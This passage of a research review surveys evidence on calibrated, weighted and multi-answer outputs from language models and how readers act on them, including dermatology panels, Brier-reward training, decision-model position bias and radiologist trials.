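Researchers can test a grade by checking whether trained raters agree on it and whether the graded results hold up in new studies. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) did both for a version of GRADE in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using 160 bodies of evidence. Two researchers graded each one, and their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* reports that other studies have found fair to substantial agreement, depending partly on the raters' experience. Raters find it hardest to agree on whether evidence from one kind of patient or treatment applies to another.

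Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether graded estimates in medical reviews remain stable as new studies arrive. They first asked 208 producers and users of such reviews what they expected. These experts thought that at least 86% of high-grade estimates would remain stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of "stable". They expected no more than 33% of the lowest-grade estimates to remain stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition.

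The shortfall among high-grade evidence is less alarming than it looks, because only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence had a high grade. The observed rates amount to 12 or 13 stable estimates, and the experts would have expected about 15. It matters more that the grades as a whole did poorly at separating stable estimates from unstable ones. Given one of each, someone using the grades would pick the stable one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

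Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, compared 150 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, with later updates of the same reviews. They counted how often a result kept both its direction and its status as statistically significant or not:

| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
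| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High grades did well here, at 27 out of 29, although the sample is small. The results for the three lower grades followed no clear order. Part of the reason may be the measure, which counts a vague result as unchanged if it was not significant before or after the update. But the sizes of the estimated effects also showed no consistent difference between those grades. An AI answer can therefore reasonably tell readers that a high-certainty finding will probably last, but it has much less basis for suggesting that a moderate-certainty finding is safer from reversal than a very low-certainty one.

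### Positions that may never be settled

Many credences, such as those for the thyroid patient's treatments, can't be checked because the correct answer never becomes known. Other questions resolve too late to be useful, and on some, there is no way to reward honest forecasts. For example, someone whose pay depends on a company's survival has no reason to report the true chance that it will go bankrupt.

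The simplest approach is to score the questions that do resolve. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer, as Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of the field. A tester could ask for the probability that each of ten studies would replicate, and then repeat one of them. Forecasters who don't know which study will be repeated do best by being honest about all ten. The same design could test a model on hundreds of medical disputes, including a few that new trials will soon settle. Good results on those few would be less reassuring about the remaining disputes if the remaining ones were harder or depended partly on values.

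Another approach is to score forecasters against one another. Paying people whenever their answers match is easy to explain, but it encourages them to say what they think others will say. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because few others will know the exact species. Scoring each person against the group's average weakens this incentive, provided everyone believes the average is closer to the truth than their own guess.

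*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and gave them ten forecasting tasks. The reciprocal group had to predict the answers of separately recruited forecasters with strong track records. This group was as accurate as the group scored against the real outcomes, and both beat the third group, which had neither incentive. A second study used the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths different policies would prevent, a question with no answer key.

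Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business, because there is little evidence that they work and most are too complicated for participants to follow. He also notes that the first of Karger's studies used an elite team as the target, rather than having two ordinary groups predict each other. A deeper problem for expert disputes is that experts who all learned the same mistake from the same guideline will predict one another very well and earn high scores even though they are wrong.

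When a dispute is purely about values, there is no credence to check. An answer can still report how many experts hold each view, and that number can be checked against a survey.

### When the answer key is a divided panel

Testers often use a panel of experts as the answer key because nothing better exists. If the panel disagrees, they usually treat its most popular answer as the truth, which penalises models for expressing uncertainty. Suppose that 70% of dermatologists call a mark benign and 30% call it malignant. Scored against the majority answer, a model that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.18, while a model that gives "benign" a probability of 1 gets a perfect 0. Scored against a randomly chosen member of the panel, the first model averages 0.42 and the second 0.60, so the first does better. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025)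 makes the same criticism of medical machine-learning tests in general.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied the problem using photographs of skin conditions in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Their test set has 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions, according to *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024), which reuses it. For each case, several dermatologists each wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses, sometimes with ties.

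The older method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Take three invented differentials for a dark red spot:

1. Haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), then melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer).
2. Melanoma, then haemangioma.
3. Haemangioma, then an ordinary mole, then melanoma.

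Haemangioma gets 2.5 points, melanoma 1.83 and the mole 0.5, which become weights of 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. A conventional test would mark "haemangioma" as the right answer, but one more dermatologist who wrote only "melanoma" would have changed the right answer to melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues replaced this single set of weights with a range of plausible ones. One of their two statistical models scatters alternative weights around the points-based result. The other, a Plackett–Luce model, assumes that a dermatologist fills in a differential by drawing conditions one at a time, each with a chance proportional to its underlying weight. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of drawing the 0.5 condition and then the 0.3 condition would be 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.3. The method infers from the differentials which weights could have produced them.

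For each case, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of weights and recorded how often the same condition ranked first, which they called the annotation certainty. It was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. They then scored four AI classifiers against every draw instead of a single answer key. The share of cases in which a classifier's three best guesses included the top condition varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on the draw, enough to change which of two similar classifiers looks better.

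The classifiers did far worse when they had to name the panel's top two or three conditions instead of only the first, and their ranking relative to one another also changed. A model that had learned to find the most likely condition could still choose the others poorly. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk didn't remove the disagreement, because many differentials included both harmless and dangerous conditions.

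The size of these effects depends on how much trust the researchers chose to place in each dermatologist. With unlimited trust, every certainty becomes 1 and the method reduces to the old one. Their models also assume that the dermatologists judge independently, and can't distinguish hard cases from careless labelling. To investigate the causes of disagreement, Stutz and colleagues reviewed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who blamed most of it on missing information or inconclusive photographs, which hiring more experts would not fix.

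In later work, Tao and colleagues showed how the choice of answer key affects calibration. They built an artificial data set in which one group of cases had a true 70 to 30 split. They then applied a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and tuned it to the majority answers. The model's calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against the real split. On four larger data sets, corrections tuned to the full spread of opinion cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with the standard one. The two medical sets used simulated disagreement, so the result for real doctors is less certain.

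Some researchers object that calibration error has no clear meaning when people disagree, because there is no correct answer to compare with. Tao and colleagues reply by defining the target as the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. This gives the measurement a clear meaning, but it then measures a practitioner share.

Prediction sets have a similar weakness. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows that sets built from majority answers contain the true label less often than their stated rate. Its remedy uses several labels per case, but guarantees only 80% when the target is 90%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a different construction that guarantees the full 90%.

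A divided panel also limits how high anyone can score. If experts split evenly between two answers, another expert will match a randomly chosen panel member half the time, the same rate as someone guessing at random. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that on such questions a test may be unable to distinguish an expert from a random guesser. Reports should therefore give a human score alongside the model's.

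*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) provides a human baseline for judging AI diagnoses. For each photograph, Dolphin and Knowles set aside one of three dermatologists, combined the differential diagnoses of the other two, and scored the excluded dermatologist and several inexpensive AI models against the result. The dermatologists' first choice matched their colleagues' combined first choice only 28.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview matched it 29.1% of the time, which would look like failure without the human figure. On an easier test, which checked whether any listed diagnosis appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologists led by 74.4% to 68.4%. The comparison covers only 78 cases, and they were harder than average.

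Matching the panel also doesn't guarantee being right about the disease. Biopsies would provide a better standard for many skin conditions, but *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* notes that even the specialists who examine the tissue agree only moderately.

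## How well do language models weight several answers?

Developers can use a proper scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in this way. Its three answers with confidences form a weighted top-3 list (a top-k list contains a model's k most probable answers).

### Rewarding a list of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and the training program makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. The usual reward for a factual question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by mentioning a second possibility. Puri and colleagues scored the whole list instead:

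Reward = number of right answers − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The first term rewards the model for correct answers anywhere on the list. The second is the Brier score, averaged over the answers. A separate format reward encourages the model to give three distinct answers and, when only one can be right, to keep its total confidence at or below 1.

For one underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the trained model gave confidences of 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for bronchitis. If the answer key accepts the first two, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.09. They average 0.31, so the reward is 2 − 0.31 = 1.69. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would give a reward of 1.99.

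The model's expected reward is highest when it states its confidence honestly. An answer that is right with probability p adds p to the expected reward, minus a penalty of p(1 − p)/3 if the model states p as its confidence. An answer with a 0.4 chance of being right therefore adds 0.40 − 0.08, or 0.32. Stating a confidence of 0.9 would reduce this to 0.24. More probable answers also add more, so the best list contains the three most probable answers with their true probabilities.

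Puri and colleagues tried this on three tasks. DDXPlus gives a patient's basic details, symptoms and history, and its answer key is a differential, so several diagnoses can be right. HotPotQA-Modified asks trivia questions that have one right answer but leaves out some or all of the passages needed to find it. MBPP sets short programming exercises that many programs can solve. The comparison model was trained to give one answer with a confidence level, and the researchers ran it three times to get three answers.

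| Task | Training | Right answers per list of three | First answer right | Calibration error of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (DDXPlus) | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 2 points |
| | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 1 point |
| Trivia (HotPotQA-Modified) | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 13 points |
| | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 31 points |
| Programming (MBPP) | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 53 points |
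| | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 37 points |

The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and the actual success rate in each group. Training on lists produced more right answers on all three tasks, partly because the single-answer model often repeated its answers when run again.

The improvement on diagnosis came with a less accurate first answer, which was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the model trained to give only one. A likely cause is that the reward counts a right answer equally in any position, so putting the best answer first earns no extra reward. A reader who looks only at the top diagnosis would be better off with the single-answer model.

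Calibration was excellent on diagnosis, with an error of 4 points across all three answers. But DDXPlus counts a diagnosis as right if it is on the reference differential, the list of plausible diagnoses. A confidence of 0.9 in pneumonia therefore means that pneumonia very probably belongs on that list, though the patient may still be unlikely to have it. That number could help a designer decide which positions to include, but comparing it with a treatment threshold as if it were the probability of disease would be a serious mistake.

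On the trivia questions, the model failed in the way described earlier, leaving no weight for answers outside its list. Its total confidence differed from the actual chance that the list contained the right answer by 44 points. Puri and colleagues attribute the error to the model's strong existing tendency to make the numbers sum to 1. Training did not remove this tendency, even though lower totals would have earned a higher reward.

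### Rewarding coverage alone

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* also trains models to give several answers, but it rewards only breadth. Its training data pair each social situation with at least five viewpoints, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. A response can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. Coverage works as before, with the training viewpoints as the defensible set, and uniqueness is the fraction of the response's viewpoints that are distinct from one another.

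Neither the reward nor the output weights the viewpoints. If a situation has ten reference viewpoints, each is worth a tenth of the coverage score, however many people hold it. The model introduces each viewpoint by name, explains it and then writes a summary, without giving any viewpoint a number or grade. A designer who wanted weights would need other training data, since a set of viewpoints doesn't record how many people hold each one.

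The reward also has no term corresponding to validity, so an extra viewpoint that matches nothing in the reference set is not penalized as long as it differs from the others. The uniqueness reward does discourage padding. When the researchers removed it, responses kept getting longer during training.

The method improves performance on what it rewards. By an automatic measure, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters adequately covered the reference viewpoints in 79% of test situations after training, compared with 32% when the researchers only prompted it to give several perspectives. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 reached 52% with the same kind of prompt. But on the separate benchmark that estimates how well real users would feel represented, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 and the best of the trained models 0.43. The trained Qwen model's large lead on the first test may therefore partly reflect practice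 on the same kind of viewpoints.

### When several answers are right

A model's confidence in an answer can fall because it doubts the answer or because other answers are also right, and the confidence score alone doesn't show which. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 factual questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question was to name one person who had won a certain award between two dates. Widening the date range added right answers without otherwise changing the question.

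They tried 15 ways of measuring a model's confidence. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Right answers to the question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Stated confidence in a single answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Stated confidence when listing several candidates | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

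As the questions became easier to answer correctly, accuracy rose but confidence fell by all of these measures. Wang and colleagues illustrate the cause with headache drugs. If a question has one right answer and a model names acetaminophen in 18 of 20 attempts, its confidence, measured by how often it repeats the same answer, is 0.9. If the question allows any over-the-counter headache drug, and the model names acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times in 20 attempts, it is right just as often, but its confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

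The third row of figures matters most for weighted answers because it covers the case where the model lists several candidates with a confidence for each. The model's average confidence was 34 points too high on questions with one right answer and only 5 points too low on questions with six. But when the researchers mixed all four kinds of question, the confidences were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 48% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Agreement among repeated answers ranked the right answer higher 75% of the time.

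This problem was worse in larger models. When the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 for the 8-billion one, probably because the larger model had learned more of the right answers and alternated among them. The models in the study date from 2024, but the effect could be stronger in newer models because of their broader knowledge.

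To remedy this, Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the answers the model produces, which raised the 75% to 77%. The sum indicates whether the model has learned the subject but not how much to trust each answer, so it can't supply the separate weights a pluralistic answer needs.

### Identical choices with different weights

Decision models are new products that return a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of them in October 2026: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The models had to choose software tools for a request, passages that help answer a question, or articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. The probabilities always add up to 1, even when several options are right.

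In one experiment, Munot gave the models five identical copies of a correct option, which differed only in their position and a random label. Each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for Luna, depending on the task. In at least 76% of their answers, d1 and Luna gave the highest probability to the copy that came first. A designer could remove much of this effect by averaging the probabilities over several orderings, but this would require more calls to the model.

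The models also gave lopsided ratings on real lists. One question was whether the tennis player Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the list contained a passage with each woman's date of birth. Answering requires both passages, but all three models rated Rubin's above 0.90 and Sharapova's below 0.10. Across the three tasks, the highest-rated correct option scored 55 to 74 points more on average than the lowest-rated correct option.

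The models' rankings were more useful than their probabilities. The models put every right option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the lists. Yet in 28% to 50% of those well-ranked lists, at least one right option got less probability than an equal split among all the options would have given it. No cutoff reliably separated right options from wrong ones. Even with the best cutoff for each task, chosen using the correct answers, the models recovered exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases. For lists of ten options, that cutoff was between 0.02 and 0.08, while TypeSafe's documentation gives an example of 0.25.

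Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoids forcing the probabilities to add up to 1. In theory, this is better for questions such as which thyroid treatments are acceptable, but in Munot's tests it recovered the exact set less often in eight of nine comparisons. The calibration error was 3 to 9 points overall and 8 to 18 points after excluding answers below 0.1, most of which concerned wrong options. A weight of 0.05 was therefore fairly trustworthy, much more so than a weight of 0.5.

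When exactly one option was right, the calibration error on lists was 1 to 14 points. Decision models may therefore work for a diagnosis with one true answer but fail for a set of acceptable treatments. They also need an explicit "none of these" option, because when Munot gave Jev and d1 lists with no right answer, they chose one anyway, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87.

### Asking for the weights

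Asking a model to weight its estimates can make it less accurate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested four compact or open-weight models on probability problems with known answers. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they gave one number directly, 7.8 when they gave several estimates, and 10.5 when they also weighted each estimate. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8.

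The weights themselves made almost no difference to accuracy. Jhang averaged the estimates in the weighted responses with and without the models' weights, and the two errors differed by only 0.05 points. Stronger models had less trouble, though they were tested on problems that stated the numbers more clearly. Giving weighted estimates increased the error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 1 point and slightly reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

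Those weights applied to rival guesses at a single number. A second experiment was closer to a list of rival positions, with three options of which exactly one was true. The same four compact or open-weight models gave probabilities in three ways:

| Method | Average error (points) | Most likely option correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| All three together, required to total 100% | 8.7 | 78% |
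| All three together, then rescaled to total 100% | 7.4 | 82% |
| Each in a separate request, then rescaled | 7.0 | 80% |

Letting the model give its numbers freely and rescaling them afterwards reduced the error by 1.3 points. The evidence for this is weak because the confidence interval almost reaches zero, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The method is easy to try, but it is suitable only if the list of answers is complete, because rescaling an incomplete list removes the residual weight left for unlisted answers.

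### Judging what a study result is worth

To estimate how likely a scientific claim is to be true, a model has to judge how much each study should change that estimate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 96,000 hypotheses built from published biology data. Each hypothesis is about how a drug affects a gene's activity in cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a gene to survive, or whether a genetic variant is linked to a human trait. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the experiment that settles the hypothesis, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

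Half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who gives each one a probability of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong models from 2026, had a significantly lower error. But given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time.

A forecaster can rank hypotheses well but score badly because its probabilities are on the wrong scale. A forecaster that gave 0.3 to every true hypothesis and 0.1 to every false one would rank them perfectly, but its squared errors would be 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. The real models' probabilities also tended to be too low, though less severely. A ranked list from such a model would be useful, but the probabilities shown with it would mislead readers.

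Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved the models. As Morgan and colleagues did with clinicians, they worked out the likelihood ratio that the model had in effect used. They then compared this ratio with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true:

Justified ratio = (model's ratio)^β

If β is 1, the model's updates are the right size. If β is 0.5, a result that led the model to multiply its odds by 4 should have led it to multiply them by only 2. Every model had a β below 1, so all of them overreacted to evidence. An untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered without reasoning first had the lowest β, 0.13. When it multiplied its odds by 100, the evidence justified a factor of about 1.8. The two frontier models overreacted less than the Qwen model did.

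Training fixed much of this. When the researchers rewarded the Qwen model for a low squared error, its β rose to 0.89, and its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 3 points on average. Another version, trained to output a number directly instead of writing text, had the lowest squared error, at 0.177, and picked the true hypothesis from a pair 82% of the time. Its updates were worse, though, with a β of 0.41, so accurate final probabilities don't guarantee that a model weighs each study properly.

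The training also transferred poorly to new fields. When the researchers trained the second version on two of the areas and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its performance on squared error. Its probabilities were still on the right scale, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have held up partly because half the hypotheses in every area were true, a fixed base rate that real scientific disputes don't have.

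Evidence grades depend partly on how directly a study bears on a claim, and the models judged this poorly. Experts had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, and the model that agreed with them most closely had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.37 with their ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Human reviewers also find relevance the hardest part of grading to agree on, so the difficulty of the task may explain some of this gap.

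### Acknowledging that sources conflict

The biology test provides tidy summaries of results, but an AI system that searches the web has to detect disagreements between its sources itself. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks a response into single claims and compares each claim with each source. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and another contradicts it. A sentence that reports both sides may not be labelled as in conflict, because a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

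Three smaller models each wrote 100 short reports on contested subjects, using web pages that disagreed. About half the claims were in conflict: 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Instructions to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by at most 2 percentage points. More detailed rules about attributing claims and noting disagreements were no more effective, and Qwen3-32B's figure rose to 56%.

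These percentages probably overstate the problem. If a report says that one source found a benefit and another found none, the method may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both, even though the report is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the more detailed instructions didn't help. Their results therefore support the claim that prompting makes little difference to this score more strongly than the claim that half of what the models wrote was misleading.

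Telling a model where its sources conflict improved its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly from search results and 89.0% on a second attempt, after being told where those results conflicted. Among the questions with conflicting sources, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

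One error in these second attempts shows that a model weighting answers may in effect count sources, without checking whether they are reliable or copied one another. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several official-looking pages claimed that chewing it was illegal too. *ConflictScore* also counts every source equally. In a small trial, accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2% when a model first judged how trustworthy each page was.

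Neither study had a model assign an evidence grade, but they suggest testing whether any model intended for grading recognises indirect evidence, and whether ten copies of a weak claim change the grade it gives that claim.

### Estimating what experts think

Published comparisons of language models with surveys of experts are hard to find. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compared six human experts' answers to a computer security survey with the answers of models playing the roles of particular experts. The humans disagreed widely. The models' answers didn't converge on the humans' or on one another's, and a model given the same role and question again gave answers that only partly overlapped with its first ones.

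The study recommends using such simulations to explore ideas, not to replace experts' judgement. However, it measured how similar individual answers were, and a model could do badly on that measure but still get the overall proportions right. The survey could give only a very rough check on proportions, because with six experts, one person changing their mind moves a share by 17 percentage points.

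In the earlier comparison with 25 physicians, most models had the opposite problem and hardly varied their decisions. Repeated answers can therefore vary too much or too little to stand in for a survey. A designer shouldn't ask a model the same question 100 times and report the split as the share of practitioners who would give each answer.

Asking a model directly what percentage of endocrinologists favour surveillance is a different task and needs its own test. That test needs surveys published after the model's training data ended, because the training data may include older results. If a suitable survey exists, quoting it is safer than either method, since the reader can see who answered and which patient they had in mind.

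### Which weights a model can supply

Credences are the kind of weight that models supply best, if the question has a checkable answer and developers have trained the model on similar cases. The calibration error was then about 3 points for the biology hypotheses and 4 for the lists of diagnoses, though the second figure concerns whether a diagnosis belongs on the list. Frontier models without that training ranked the biology hypotheses usefully but gave poor probabilities. Medical results also vary, as the earlier tests on rheumatology and pneumonia cases showed.

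When a model must pick a set of acceptable answers, its error depends heavily on the format and the task. Even when the decision models ranked right options above wrong ones, their probabilities often failed to separate the two. A designer who needs such a set can order the candidates by the model's ranking, but should test any cutoff on cases with known answers before relying on it.

No comparable error figure supports using a model's own evidence grades or its own estimates of the share of practitioners who favour each option. For the thyroid patient, an AI system could take the grades from the certainty ratings in the American guidelines and the shares from the Greek survey. Before it adds its own probabilities for events such as tumour growth, its developers should compare its forecasts with the records of earlier patients.

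## How do people act on ranked lists and unranked sets?

Even a good ranking helps little if readers misuse it. Decision theory describes how an ideal reader would act on weights or an unranked set, but real readers may trust the top entry too much or stop looking for answers the list leaves out. Most experiments on this behavior use diagnoses or photographs, because researchers can then compare people's choices with a known right answer.

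### Radiologists with a ranked differential

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases each to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

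The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. One group of 24 had no help from a language model. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, mistakes included, in one of three formats:

- Single answer: one diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists).
- Ranked differential: five diagnoses from most to least likely, with a short reason for each (30 radiologists).
- Step-by-step reasoning: one diagnosis and the argument that led to it (23 radiologists).

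Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate in their diagnoses than the group without help. The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw a single answer and 2.5 points for those who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and either of these gains could be due to chance. Accuracy was 9.7 points higher with the reasoning than with the ranked list (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 16.3).

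One likely reason is that radiologists found it hard to reject a wrong answer at the top of a list. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first entry on its list of possible diagnoses.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Only diagnosis right | Only explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
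| Ranked differential | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

All three groups usually agreed with GPT-4 when it was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists who saw only one diagnosis rejected it about 70% of the time, whether or not they also saw the reasoning, but those who saw the ranked list usually wrote down its first entry.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many tumours in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 ranked metastatic carcinoma first in its list of possible diagnoses, followed by orbital lymphoma, two other disorders of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Melanoma was not on the list, although GPT-4 named it when it reasoned step by step.

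The first entry was right in 13 of the 20 cases, the second in another three, and the third, fourth and fifth in none. A radiologist who always chose the first entry would have scored 65%, and one who always picked the right diagnosis when it was listed would have scored 80%.

The 80% rate of following wrong entries probably overstates the list's influence, because a match counts as following even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. The differential was also wrong in seven cases, compared with five for the single answer and four for the reasoning, and those seven might have included more cases with a tempting wrong answer. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 2.8 times as high with the reasoning as with the differential.

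They also looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. In these cases, the differential group scored 95.8%, the reasoning group 94.0% and the group without help 77.6%. GPT-4 was presumably right in nearly all of them, given the high scores, so the ranked list seems to have done no harm when its first entry was correct. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so following it was often sensible. The problem with the differential was that radiologists followed it almost as readily when it was wrong.

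The experiment has other limits. It used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked differential may suit more accurate models better. The differential and the step-by-step answer differed in depth of reasoning as well as number of diagnoses. No group saw the five diagnoses in an unranked list or with numerical probabilities, so the results can't show whether an unranked list would have led to fewer mistakes.

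### Confidences on easy and hard images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, came closer to testing weights against none. They paid 600 people to label 16 photographs each, with a bonus for every correct answer. There were 1,000 possible labels, which participants could search. A quarter of the participants had no other help. The rest saw predictions from an image-recognition network in one of three displays:

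- The most probable label, with the network's confidence in it.
- The ten most probable labels in order, with a confidence for each.
- A prediction set with no confidences, built to contain the right label 95% of the time.

Some photographs resembled the network's training images. The researchers made others unfamiliar by adding heavy blur, snow or frost. They also sorted the images into easy and hard by how much probability the network gave the right label.

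On easy unfamiliar images, all three displays always included the right label. People chose it 89.6% of the time when they saw one label with a confidence, 85.7% with ten labels and confidences, and 79.5% with a set. The network's first label was right every time, so people who saw a high confidence were right to stop looking. People with a set had no confidences to go by and more chances to choose a wrong label. The length of the sets may also explain part of the gap, since they averaged 5 labels for half of these images and 28 for the other half.

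The pattern was different for hard, unfamiliar images. The table separates images with relatively short sets, averaging 30 labels, from those with long sets, averaging 91.

| Display | Short sets: right label shown | Short sets: people correct | Long sets: right label shown | Long sets: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| One label with confidence | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
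| Ten labels with confidences | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

The distortions made the network's confidences unreliable, so the numbers now drew attention to wrong labels. On the images with long sets, people who saw ten labels with confidences did 22 points worse than people who saw no predictions. People who saw the sets avoided this drop because the sets grew until they usually included the right label. But they did no better than people without predictions, which suggests that searching through 91 labels was about as hard as starting from scratch.

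The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the confidences, because the ten-label list was also much shorter than the sets and missed the right label far more often. The researchers had also sorted the sets by the network's confidence, even though they showed no numbers. The experiment therefore compared a ranked list of fixed length that had numbers with ranked lists of varying length that did not.

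Across all the images in the experiment, people were right 66% of the time with sets, 64% with ten labels, 63% with one label and 41% without predictions. The choice of display mattered much less on average than for particular kinds of image. A designer who tested a display only on a typical mix of images could miss that showing confidences helps on easy images and hurts on hard ones.

Users' opinions would not have revealed these differences either. Participants said they would pay an average of $1.84 to use the ten-label display again and $1.78 to use the sets, although each display had raised their expected bonus by only about 90 cents to a dollar. Similarly, the radiologists found GPT-4's advice about equally helpful in every format, but only one format clearly improved their diagnoses.

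Simulated readers are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) evaluates prediction sets with two simulated readers. One always picks the right label if the set contains it, and the other picks a label from the set at random. With the long sets in the table, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second about 1%. These estimates are too far apart to guide a designer, and real people scored 51%, roughly halfway between them.

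### Flat lists whose length varies

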